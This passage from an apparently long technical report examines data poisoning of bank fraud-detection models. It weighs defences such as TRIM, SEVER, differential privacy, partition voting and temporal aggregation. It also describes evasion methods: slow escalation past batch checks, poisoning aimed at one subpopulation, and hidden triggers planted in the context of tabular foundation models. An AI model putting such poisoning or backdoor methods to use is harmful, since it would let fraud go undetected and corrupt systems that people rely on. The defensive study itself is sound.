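D = ν / (1 − ν)

If an attacker controls 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov compared this limit with 20 kinds of attack on web servers and calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of an attack calculated to need 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

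They also analysed a safeguard for cases where the centre moves so far that the detector starts to reject honest data. If the false-positive rate passes a set limit, the system restores a safe earlier version and stops updating. In a bank, a busy holiday could trigger this safeguard and stop the updates just when customers' habits are changing.

The limit is reassuringly small for a bank-wide boundary. At the highest poisoning rate in the Politecnico simulations, about one row in 2,300, the centre could move by at most 0.0004 radii. But many aggregated features compare a payment with the customer's own history, and a thief can account for a much larger share of that history. If he makes a third of the payments from an account, the limit rises to half a radius.

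The formula also assumes that honest data keep the same average. If customers' habits are changing, honest payments no longer pull the centre back to where it started, and the bank can't tell how much of the movement came from the attacker. The result applies to one simple detector that uses no labels, so it gives no guarantee for a random forest or XGBoost. The timing of bad examples can matter too. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* that models were easier to damage when their updates shrank rapidly over time.

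### Drift detectors built to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector to follow real changes while resisting false ones. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels. It processes 25 to 100 examples at a time and tracks the trend in its reconstruction error. The detector signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the next one.

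Two additions limit the effect of poisoned data on the network itself. One reduces the influence of extreme examples during training. The other models noise separately and can switch off inputs that appear corrupted. In the researchers' tests, the first helped more against scattered bad examples and the second against coherent groups of them.

The tests compared the new detector with five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams, six of them artificial. The real streams covered subjects such as particle physics and network intrusion, and none contained payments. One set of tests changed 5% to 25% of the labels at random, and another inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each. With the standard detectors, accuracy often fell close to random guessing under heavy label changes, and below it when there were many artificial groups. The new detector ranked first on every stream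 in both sets of tests, and accuracy with it never dropped sharply under label changes.

The paper's summary score is confusing because its formula measures lost performance, but higher values count as better in the tables. The accuracy results still support the ranking.

The attacks were much larger than a thief's would be. Even the smallest share of changed labels was more than 100 times the highest poisoning rate in the Politecnico simulations. The inserted groups also came from artificial data generators, not from an attacker who started with ordinary behaviour and slowly changed it. It is therefore unclear whether the detector would notice a few dozen thefts that resemble honest transfers. It might also mistake the first users of a new payment service for poison, because they too form a small, unfamiliar group.

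Combining a drift detector with human review can make a large attack less effective. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that adding more poison sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success, because the poisoned files began to stand out and the drift detector sent them to analysts. The study used computer programs rather than bank transactions, and the effect would probably not occur if a thief sent only a few ordinary-looking transfers.

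### Reject on negative impact

Instead of asking whether a batch looks different, a bank can measure what the batch does to the detector. This test, called "reject on negative impact", has four steps:

1. Train a model on data that the bank already trusts.
2. Train another with the same settings on the same data plus the new batch.
3. Run both models on a trusted set that neither of them trained on.
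4. Hold back the batch if the model trained on it makes more errors, by more than a set margin.

The bank should repeat the comparison with different random samples, because two training runs can differ by chance.

Nelson and colleagues proposed the test in their study of the SpamBayes filter and applied it to single emails. It separated the emails in a general attack from ordinary spam, but it did not pick out emails designed to make the filter block one particular future message. Because that message had not arrived yet, the harm did not show up in the filter's results on the trusted emails. A bank faces the same problem with targeted fraud.

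A bank could not test every payment separately. If one training run takes 20 minutes, ten million runs would take about 380 years on one machine. Dividing the month's payments into 50 batches would require 51 runs, or 17 hours, and repeating them five times would take about three and a half days. Larger batches require fewer training runs, but a few bad rows have less effect on the result, and rejecting a batch throws away more honest data.

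Harm to a few people is also hard to see in an overall error rate. Suppose poison makes the detector wrong about 30 of a bank's million customers. A trusted set with one payment from each of 50,000 randomly chosen customers would include, on average, only 1.5 of those 30. If the detector normally makes 1,000 errors on this set, the total would rise to about 1,001 or 1,002. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed could change the total by more than that.

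Separate results for each kind of fraud are more sensitive than the overall error rate. If the trusted set contains 20 cases of one kind and the new model misses five more of them than the old model did, recall for that kind falls by 25 percentage points, while the overall error rate rises by only 0.01 points. But a bank that checks 200 groups, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect about two false alarms at every retraining.

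An attacker who escalates slowly can get past this test too. If the bank tolerates a loss of up to 0.5 points of recall per batch and each weekly batch lowers recall by 0.2 points, every batch passes, but the detector loses 1.6 points in eight weeks. The bank therefore also needs to compare each new model with an older one trained entirely on checked data.

The trusted set also has to include recent payments. If it predates the instalment service, it can't show that a new batch reduces false alarms for the service's customers, and the bank may reject a real change in behaviour. If investigators have checked some of the new payments, the test can distinguish the two cases. A batch of honest instalment payments should reduce false alarms on the checked payments, while a batch of missed thefts should make the detector miss more confirmed thefts.

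## Which training methods limit the harm from poison that gets through?

Some poison will get past every check on transactions, labels and batches, so researchers have also studied training methods that limit how far a few bad rows can shift the model. These methods have done well in experiments where poison was plentiful and the defender knew how much there was. They look much weaker against a handful of missed frauds. Most of them reduce the influence of rows that the model fits badly, but a detector fits its own missed frauds well. Such methods can also reduce the influence of the first confirmed cases of a new kind of fraud, because the detector fits those badly.

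### The aim of robust training

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the goal of robust training. An attacker inspects n clean rows and replaces any share ε of them with rows of his choice. Whatever the attacker chose, training should produce a model θ̂ whose average loss on clean data, F(θ̂), is close to F(θ*), the lowest such loss of any model.

For their own method, SEVER, they prove a limit on this gap when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, as in logistic regression). With at least 90% probability, the gap is no more than a constant times rσ√ε, plus a term for imprecise fitting. The size of the range allowed for the weights is r, and σ measures how much the clean rows differ in how they change the weights during training. The limit doesn't grow with the number of features, which is useful for detectors that have hundreds.

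But F is an average over all payments, and fraud barely affects it. If 20 of ten million transfers are missed frauds, √ε is about 0.14%. A detector that missed every known fraud would be wrong on only 0.002% of transfers, so the theorem wouldn't rule out such a detector even if r, σ and the constant all equalled 1. A bank can make the average more sensitive to fraud by giving frauds extra weight in training, but false reports of fraud then get the same extra weight.

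### TRIM: drop the rows with the largest errors

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed TRIM for models that predict a number. The defender has N rows and assumes that p of them are bad, which leaves n = N − p good ones. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Fit a first model, either to all the rows or to a random n of them.
2. Calculate every row's error under that model and keep the n rows with the smallest errors.
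3. Refit the model on those rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

Suppose a model predicts customers' monthly spending as w times their monthly income. Four honest customers earn €2,000, €4,000, €6,000 and €8,000 and each spend half their income. An attacker adds a false customer who earns €8,000 and spends nothing. The first fit to all five rows gives w = 0.33, with errors of about €350, €700, €1,040 and €1,390 for the honest customers and €2,610 for the false one. If the defender sets p to 1, TRIM drops the false customer, and the next fit gives the correct value, w = 0.5. If the defender sets p to 2, TRIM must also drop an honest customer.

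Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with poison making up as much as 20% of the training data. On house prices, their attack multiplied the mean squared error of one common model by 60. With TRIM, the error stayed within about 1% of the clean model's in every test.

These results depend on a good value for p. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested assumed poison shares from zero to 10%. The error increased when the assumed share was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and also when it was too high, because useful clean rows were removed. Most such defences assume that the defender knows the poisoned share, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call unrealistic. A bank that guessed 1% would delete 100,000 of its ten million transfers to remove 20 missed frauds.

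Even with the right p, TRIM's guarantee has a gap that matters for fraud. If α is the number of bad rows divided by the number of clean ones, the best solution to TRIM's problem has an average squared error, on at least a share 1 − α of the clean rows, of no more than

(1 + α/(1 − α)) × the clean model's training loss

When α is 20%, the multiplier is 1.25. The theorem doesn't cover the remaining clean rows, and there can be as many of them as there are bad rows. With 20 bad rows, the 20 clean rows left unprotected could be every confirmed fraud of one kind. The algorithm may also stop at a worse solution than the one the theorem applies to.

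### SEVER: drop the rows that pull hardest in one direction

SEVER looks at gradients. A row's gradient shows in which direction, and how strongly, that row would change the model's weights. To shift a model, bad rows need gradients that are large and point roughly the same way. The algorithm looks for that pattern:

1. Train the model in the usual way.
2. Calculate each row's gradient g<sub>i</sub> and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
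3. Find the direction v along which these differences vary most.
4. Give each row the score ((g<sub>i</sub> − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the rows with the highest scores, retrain and repeat.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on the Enron spam data, using an attack that Koh and colleagues had built to pass ordinary screens. A filter trained on clean data misclassified 3% of emails. With poison equal to 1% of the clean data, SEVER's worst error over 96 versions of the attack was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences. With 3% poison, its worst error rose to 13.5%, because some poisoned emails had no gradient until SEVER had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less.

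The defender again has to choose how many rows to remove. For classification, the researchers removed the same share of each class in each of r rounds:

share removed = (all rows ÷ rows in the smaller class) × ε/r

This formula allows for an attacker who puts all his rows in the smaller class, but it works poorly when that class is tiny. For ten million transfers with 200 known frauds and 20 missed ones, two rounds that each remove 5% of each class would delete about 20 of the known frauds and nearly a million legitimate transfers. Since missed frauds are labelled legitimate, a bank could keep all its confirmed frauds and remove far fewer legitimate rows, but it would still have to guess ε.

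SEVER also works best when clean gradients don't vary strongly in any one direction. The researchers acknowledge that real data often do. Honest one-off payments, such as deposits on flats, might cause this kind of variation, and SEVER would then remove them.

### Capping what each row can do

A gentler approach keeps every row but limits its influence. Huber regression uses a squared loss for small errors and a linear loss for large ones, so a row's influence stops growing once its error is large. A bounded loss goes further by capping the loss itself. For a detector that outputs a probability, one bounded loss is 1 minus the probability it gives to the row's label.

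These losses handle occasional gross errors better than planned attacks. In the house price tests, Jagielski and colleagues found that Huber regression had more than three times the error of the undefended model. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that bad rows can reinforce one another and end up with lower losses than the real data. Capping high losses then reduces the influence of real rows instead of bad ones.

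Differentially private training limits each row's influence more strictly. At each step, the algorithm shortens any row's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total. Its designers wanted to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in the training set, but limiting each row's influence also limits poisoning. Under the strictest form of the method, changing one row can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>b</sup>, where b is the privacy setting. For k rows, the limit is e<sup>kb</sup>.

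With b = 1, a single row can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, but for 20 rows the maximum factor is about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. Setting b to 0.05 lowers the maximum for 20 rows to 2.7. The noise that limits the effect of 20 missed thefts also limits the effect of 20 newly confirmed frauds. If training without those frauds had a 10% chance of producing a detector that caught their pattern, training with them could raise that chance to 27% at most.

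There is also some evidence against relying on differential privacy. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) cites an attack on image classifiers that still worked against it.

### Practising on wrong labels

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, a method based on the support vector machine (SVM) that repeatedly gives the model wrong labels during training. An SVM gives each training row a weight λ, and the rows with large weights mostly determine the boundary between the classes. In each round, FLORAL ranks the rows by λ, picks k at random from the top B, reverses their labels and updates the model with one training step.

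The ranking reflects how a capable attacker would choose which rows to mislabel. Rows far on the wrong side of the boundary have the largest losses, but they are easy to spot. Wrong labels do more harm on the rows that determine the boundary. Bal and colleagues report that as the number of wrong labels grew, FLORAL stayed more accurate than the methods they compared it with. They also prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, but this doesn't limit the resulting model's errors.

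An SVM's weights must add up to the same total for each class, so if a dataset has 200 frauds and ten million legitimate transfers, individual frauds will tend to have high weights. FLORAL would therefore probably often relabel frauds as legitimate. This imitates missed frauds, but it also removes scarce examples of fraud, at least for that round. The artificial frauds that Paladini and colleagues used instead add examples labelled as fraud.

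### Stronger regularisation is no cure

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. The two models that Jagielski and colleagues studied most closely, ridge regression and LASSO, both use it, but poison still did serious harm in the drug dose tests. With 20% poison, the median change in a patient's predicted dose was 151% for ridge and 139% for LASSO. The researchers did not vary the strength of the penalty, so the tests don't show whether a stronger one would have helped.

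A simple calculation shows when it can. Suppose a ridge model has one weight for an unusual kind of transfer, and that the model predicts 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. If m transfers of this kind include f labelled frauds, and no other feature matters, the fitted weight is

w = f / (m + λ)

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Take 100 such transfers, of which 30 are frauds, and suppose the bank has missed 20 of them.

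| Penalty | Weight with correct labels | Weight with 20 missed frauds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The missed frauds remove two-thirds of the weight at every setting. A stronger penalty only brings the remaining fraud signal closer to zero.

Regularisation helps against a few isolated false reports. If the training data contains only one transfer of some kind, and it is an honest one that somebody reported as fraud, the model gives that kind a weight of 1 without a penalty and about 0.01 with λ = 100. But a new kind of genuine fraud would get the same low weight after its first case.

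### Logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees

Wrong labels affect banks' usual models in different ways. Logistic regression uses one set of weights for all payments, so a mislabelled row shifts every score a little, but many correctly labelled rows can outweigh it. Each tree in a random forest divides payments into small groups, and the forest averages the trees' results, which dilutes scattered errors. A cluster of similar errors can still outnumber the correct labels in a group in many trees.

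XGBoost and other boosted-tree models fit each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, so they can end up fitting false labels too. Researchers therefore often regard wrong labels as a weakness of boosting. This applies more to false reports of fraud than to missed frauds. If the current trees give a missed fraud a score of 0.10, its error for the next tree is only 0.10, because it is labeled as honest. An honest payment with the same score but falsely reported as fraud has an error of 0.90.

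Two recent comparisons disagree about which models best withstand poisoned data. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to part of a training set of 8,000 images, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table shows the percentage of 2,000 test images that each model classified correctly.

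| Data | Model | No wrong labels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Clothing | Linear SVM | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

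*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) compares ten models on sorting 8,054 malicious programs into seven families, with between 10% and 100% of the training labels changed at random. The random forest was the least robust, losing accuracy steadily from the start as more labels were changed. XGBoost and LightGBM, both boosted-tree programs, did only slightly better. An SVM was almost unaffected until more than 60% of the labels were wrong, and a small neural network did slightly better still. An older form of boosting was also robust, so the results don't show that boosted trees as a group are either robust or fragile.

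The two studies used different data, features and model settings, and neither shows why their results disagree. Wrong labels are also less harmful with seven families than they would be in fraud detection, which has only two labels. If errors spread evenly over the other six families, the correct label remains the most common until about 86% of labels are wrong, compared with 50% when there are only two. Neither ranking is a good reason for a bank to change its model, particularly since the Politecnico studies also disagreed about random forests.

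Random label errors also do less harm than deliberately chosen ones. In the digits test, 20% random label errors multiplied logistic regression's error by 1.7. When Paudice and colleagues corrupted the most harmful 20% of labels in a smaller test with two digits, a linear classifier's error rose sixfold. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only rough.

A model that handles random errors well can still be vulnerable to targeted attacks. Khan and Abusaqer also added a small white square to 5% of the digit images and labelled them as zeros. The random forest's ordinary accuracy stayed at 94.8%, but it classified every non-zero digit that carried the square as a zero.

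Randomly changing labels in a bank's data would mostly mark honest payments as fraud. If 5% of the labels on ten million transfers were changed, about 500,000 honest payments would be relabelled as fraud, but only ten of the 200 known frauds would be relabelled as legitimate. That would test resistance to many false fraud reports but reveal little about missed fraud.

### New frauds fit worse than missed ones

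The table compares four rows, scored by a detector that is due for retraining. "Pull" is how strongly a row pushes the detector's output towards the row's label. The bounded loss is 1 minus the probability the detector gives to that label.

| Row | Label | Fraud score | Ordinary loss | Pull, ordinary loss | Pull, bounded loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed €400 theft | Legitimate (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
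| Odd but honest payment | Legitimate | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Fraud of a familiar kind | Fraud | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| First fraud of a new kind | Fraud | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

A version of TRIM that removed only the row with the highest loss would drop the new fraud, the most valuable row in the table. The bounded loss would keep that row but cut its pull on the model by 96%, while cutting the missed theft's pull by only 10%. Both methods treat a large disagreement between model and label as a sign of a bad label, but in fraud detection it often means that criminals have found a new kind of fraud.

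A bank could forbid the algorithm to trim confirmed frauds. The algorithm would then trim unusual but honest payments, and the missed theft would stay in the training data. Over many retrainings, the bank would lose its examples of unusual honest behaviour, as it would with an overly strict anomaly screen.

Experiments on images also suggest that loss is a poor guide to which training examples do the damage. Yang and colleagues studied 500 slightly altered images that an attacker had added to make a network misclassify one particular picture. When they trained the network from scratch, only 8% of the altered images made the attack succeed. Dropping the images with the highest losses removed a larger share of clean images and did not eliminate the harmful ones.

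The EPIC method drops training images whose gradients resemble no other image's. It made several attacks on image classifiers ineffective with little loss of accuracy. It seems poorly suited to payments because it could keep 20 missed frauds that share a pattern and drop the first case of a new fraud, which might resemble no other transaction.

### Poison aimed at one small group

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker whose position is closer to a thief's. He wants a model to fail on one group of similar cases and work normally elsewhere. He does not need to see the model or its training data, only a separate sample of the same kind of data. He finds a group in that sample, copies some of its members and adds the copies to the training data with the wrong label.

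One test used census records of 48,843 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers sorted similar people into 100 groups. An attack with 48 poisoned rows then raised the error on new members of one group by 67 percentage points. Across the five worst-hit groups, the error rose by an average of 37 points, with about 45 poisoned rows each. In a comparable test with half as much poison relative to the group's size, accuracy outside the five worst-hit groups fell by about 1.4%.

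The researchers then tried TRIM and SEVER on a model that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. They gave both defences the exact number of poisoned images. The table shows the rise in error, in percentage points, for each of four groups when the attacker added twice as many images as that group contained.

| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
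| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM repaired the damage almost completely for one group and made it slightly worse for another. On film reviews, it had no effect on a smaller language model and reduced the damage by only about 8% on a larger one. In a small artificial example of how TRIM can fail, the researchers added 30 poisoned points to a group of 20 genuine ones. The model learned the false label for that group, so TRIM removed the genuine points because they had the larger errors.

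Two defences designed for hidden triggers did no better. Activation clustering, which groups images by the network's internal response to them, found every poisoned photograph but also discarded a quarter of the training set. The added error on the targeted group fell only from 22 to 19 points. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poison, but the added error grew to 29 points.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some models can't avoid this problem. If a model decides each group's label from that group's rows alone, as nearest-neighbour methods roughly do, an attacker only has to outvote the group with poisoned rows. For a group that makes up a share s of n rows, fewer than 2sn poisoned rows are enough, with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−sn/2</sup>. For a kind of transfer with 20 examples among ten million, fewer than 40 poisoned rows would almost certainly be enough.

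The theorem doesn't cover every model and applies only to defences that work without human help. In the experiments, accuracy didn't fall to zero for any of the attacked groups. The researchers suggest that a varied, carefully labelled validation set might expose such attacks if the defender knows which groups to check. This is a reason for a bank to label some payments of each risky kind rather than rely on the training algorithm to infer the correct labels from the disputed rows.

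### Models that read labelled rows at prediction time

Tabular foundation models could replace retraining with a faster way to update a fraud detector. Developers train such a model once on a large collection of tables. To classify a new row, a user gives the model that row and some labelled rows, called the context, and the model infers the pattern without changing its weights. A bank would keep the detector current by refreshing the context. A missed fraud could therefore influence decisions as soon as it entered the context, and would stop doing so as soon as the bank removed it.

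Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on recognising attacks in two sets of network traffic. Each context had 2,000 rows, half of them attacks, and the researchers repeated every test five times.

They first relabelled some attacks in the context as harmless. On one dataset, both models still classified more than 99% of new traffic correctly at a relabelling rate of 10%. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 classified 98.9% correctly and TabICL 88.2%. Results on the other dataset were similar.

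A hidden trigger caused much more harm with far fewer poisoned rows. The researchers set a few features to an extreme value in ten of the 2,000 rows and labelled those rows harmless. When new attacks carried the same values, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of them as harmless on the first dataset and 100% on the second. TabICL misclassified 99.7% on both. Accuracy on ordinary traffic remained close to perfect, even with many more poisoned rows. A thief could rarely set a bank's aggregated features to such extreme values, but might be able to repeat an unusual combination of raw features.

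Drawing up to 20% of the context from genuine, correctly labelled rows near the boundary between the classes did no consistent harm. This is mildly reassuring for a bank whose labels are right, though the researchers tested only one way of choosing the rows.

The study also included XGBoost, which the trigger never fooled. But the researchers trained XGBoost on clean data in the relabelling and trigger tests, so this result doesn't show that it resists poison. Citing other work, they note that triggers in the training data can affect XGBoost too.

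A bank's exposure would depend on how it chose the context. If it drew 1,000 rows labelled legitimate at random from ten million, the chance of including any of 20 missed frauds would be only about 0.2%. If it instead looked up the past payments most similar to the one it was scoring, the context would often include a repeat thief's earlier thefts, labelled legitimate. TRIM and SEVER don't apply directly, because they work by refitting a model and the bank doesn't fit one. But a fixed context of 2,000 rows is small enough for investigators to check every label, which no bank could do for ten million transfers.

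## Can any defence guarantee that a decision has not been changed by poison?

Yes, but the guarantee is narrow. A certificate is a proof that a given decision would have been the same whatever poison an attacker had added, up to a stated limit. Training methods such as TRIM and SEVER do not provide this proof for individual payments. The main way to get a certificate is to train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their votes, so that each bad row can corrupt only one vote. This has worked well on simple images, but a bank has few known frauds to divide among the models.

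A certified decision can still be wrong. Suppose a detector accepts the €400 theft, and a certificate shows that no ten poisoned rows could have changed this. The detector would have missed the theft on clean data too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases in which the decision is both correct and certified. Even this figure can mislead because fraud is so rare. A detector that accepts every payment, whatever its training data, would have a certified accuracy of 99.998% on credit transfers yet catch no fraud. A bank would need to know the certified recall, the share of frauds that the detector provably still catches.

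### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the best-known method:

1. Assign each training row to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the row itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let every model vote on each new payment, and choose the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing a row changes one part, so it can change only one vote. A vote that switches sides narrows the winner's lead by two. If a tie counts as "legitimate", a "fraud" decision therefore survives any

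r = (votes for fraud − votes for legitimate − 1) / 2

poisoned rows, rounded down. With 100 models and a vote of 70 to 30, r is 19. A twentieth bad row could make the vote 50 to 50, and the bank would accept the payment. The proof assumes that every bad row lands in a different part and switches that part's vote, so real poison will usually do less.

Changing a label counts as two changes, because it removes one row and adds another, possibly in a different part. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can change only labels. This version ignores labels when it assigns rows to parts, so a wrong label affects only one vote. It also lets every model use features learned from all the unlabelled data. It suits missed frauds if the bank wants to know whether its decision would have been the same had those payments been labelled correctly.

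The table shows their results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the largest attack that at least half of the test images provably withstood.

| Data and attack | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits, rows added or removed | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, rows added or removed | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
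| Photographs, rows added or removed | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, rows added or removed | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs, labels changed | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Photographs, labels changed | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

More parts allow a larger lead but leave each model with less data. On the photographs, going from 50 to 250 parts weakened the models so much that the guarantee shrank. Features learned without labels largely solved this problem, but a bank would need equally good features for payments.

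In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a similar result for bagging, in which each model trains on a random sample of the data and samples can overlap. They trained 1,000 models on 100 digit images each, and certified accuracy was 91.1% with 100 poisoned training images. Their certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty, because the method estimates the vote from a limited number of random samples.

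### Too few frauds to share out

The bank in the earlier example, with ten million transfers and 200 known frauds, would need at least 41 parts to certify a "fraud" decision against 20 missed frauds, even if every model votes "fraud". Each part would contain about five known frauds. To certify the decision against 64 missed frauds, a typical number in the Politecnico simulations, the bank would need 129 parts with one or two known frauds each. Models trained on so few frauds would seldom agree on any but the most obvious cases.

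Bagging has the same problem. If an attacker only adds rows, Jia and colleagues' limit on their number is just under

n × ((1 + g)<sup>1/m</sup> − 1)

where n is the number of training rows, m is the number in each sample, and g is the gap between the two labels' shares of the vote. With samples of a million transfers, each model sees about 20 known frauds, but even a unanimous vote withstands only six added rows. With samples of 100,000, it withstands 69, but each model sees about two frauds.

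This trade-off may be unavoidable. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a model needs n clean rows to get a decision right, a training set of N rows can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If a model needs a million transfers to recognise some kind of theft, a training set of ten million can tolerate around ten poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. The conjecture implies that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible. Improvements within that factor are still worthwhile. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises the provable limits by using each row in several models.

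A more promising improvement for banks is to measure how many wrong labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to switch its vote. Suppose three models all vote "fraud", and it would take at least 5, 8 and 12 wrong labels to switch their votes. An attacker has to switch two of them to change the majority, which takes at least 13 wrong labels, so the decision survives 12. Counting votes alone would certify it against only one wrong label.

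Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, applied this idea to the photographs. With 10 parts, half of the correctly classified images withstood 219 wrong labels, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data did better still. Using 10 parts would give the bank 20 known frauds in each instead of a fraction of one. However, the calculations cover only wrong labels, and they are exact for infinitely wide neural networks but only approximate for real ones. It might also take very few wrong labels to change the vote of a model trained on 20 known frauds.

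Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, faced a similar shortage of labels when classifying items in a network. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 79% without partitioning to about 40% with 80 parts. They raised accuracy by having the model in each part label more items and adding its most confident answers to the training data. A bank could try the same, but a model trained on only five frauds would probably label any unfamiliar theft "legitimate" and then train on that mistake.

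### Limiting when the attack began

A bank rarely knows how many frauds it has missed. Instead of limiting the number of poisoned rows, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the timing of the attack and let the attacker add any number of rows within those limits. They define an attack's earliness as the number of periods from its first poisoned row to the end of data collection, including the first and last periods. Its duration is the number of periods from the first poisoned row to the last.

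Temporal aggregation is a defence suited to a detector that a bank retrains regularly. At the end of each period, the bank trains one new model on recent data and keeps the older models unchanged. The latest k models then vote. If an attack began τ periods ago, it can have affected only the τ newest models. A decision is therefore certified if it would stand even with all of those models voting against it.

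Suppose a bank keeps nine monthly models and wants to certify a "fraud" decision against an attack that began three months ago. Only the votes of the six older models are safe.

| Older models, fraud to legitimate | Worst possible total | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 5 to 1 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 4 to 2 | 4 to 5 | No |

If the bank uses weekly models and an attack began eight weeks ago, it needs at least 17 models to guarantee that poison hasn't changed a decision, even when they all vote "fraud". The nine older models would still outvote the eight newer ones if all eight would have voted "legitimate" without the poison. With 16 models, the worst case is a tie, which counts as "legitimate".

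The bank can use the votes to work out how early an attack must have started to change a decision. If all nine monthly models vote "fraud", only an attack that began at least five months ago could have changed the result. Ruling out attacks of a given duration takes more votes if each model trains on several periods, because a short burst of poison then affects several models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 *HuffPost* headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates and tested the models on the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.1% correctly. A vote among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. A sizeable share of headlines remained certified against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

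For a bank, this method has two advantages over splitting the data at random. Each monthly model can use all of that month's known frauds, about 200 in the running example. The bank also trains only one new model per month, though it has to run all nine on every payment.

A limit on earliness also covers some indirect harm. If poison causes the next detector to miss other thieves' frauds, those frauds enter later training data with wrong labels. A certificate that counts only the attacker's own rows leaves out these mislabelled frauds, but the limit on earliness includes them because they all date from after the attack began.

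The method depends on reliable dates and assumes that the attacker cannot alter rows from before the attack. The bank itself records when each payment was made, but a false dispute can change the label on a payment made months ago. To keep the proof valid, the bank would have to date each row by its latest label change, or leave the older models untouched when such disputes arrive.

The proof also compares the data with what the bank would have collected without this attacker. That "clean" data includes missed frauds by other thieves, who may have been active for years. The certificate therefore does not protect against a long-standing pattern of missed fraud.

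### Old models and new fraud

A vote that resists several months of poison also takes several months to respond to a new kind of fraud, and thieves could exploit that delay without poisoning anything. Suppose a new kind of theft appears, investigators label it promptly, and each new monthly model recognises it. With nine models, the vote does not change until five of them recognise the theft, which takes five months. With 17 weekly models, it takes nine weeks.

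The best amount of training history varied with the topic of the headlines. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59.0% of the time, but one trained on the latest 12 months was right 25.6% of the time. For headlines about college, the longer history raised accuracy from 42.3% to 57.3%. Training on only recent data is probably better for new scams, as it was for world news, while rare but stable kinds of fraud may benefit from more history.

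A bank could react faster by flagging a payment whenever at least two of the nine models vote "fraud", which would catch the new theft after two months. To hide a familiar fraud that all nine models recognise, poison would have to change eight of their votes. But two months of false fraud reports could be enough to block honest customers. Old models might also keep flagging a new instalment service for months after the latest model had learned that it was harmless.

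### Alert thresholds and customer histories

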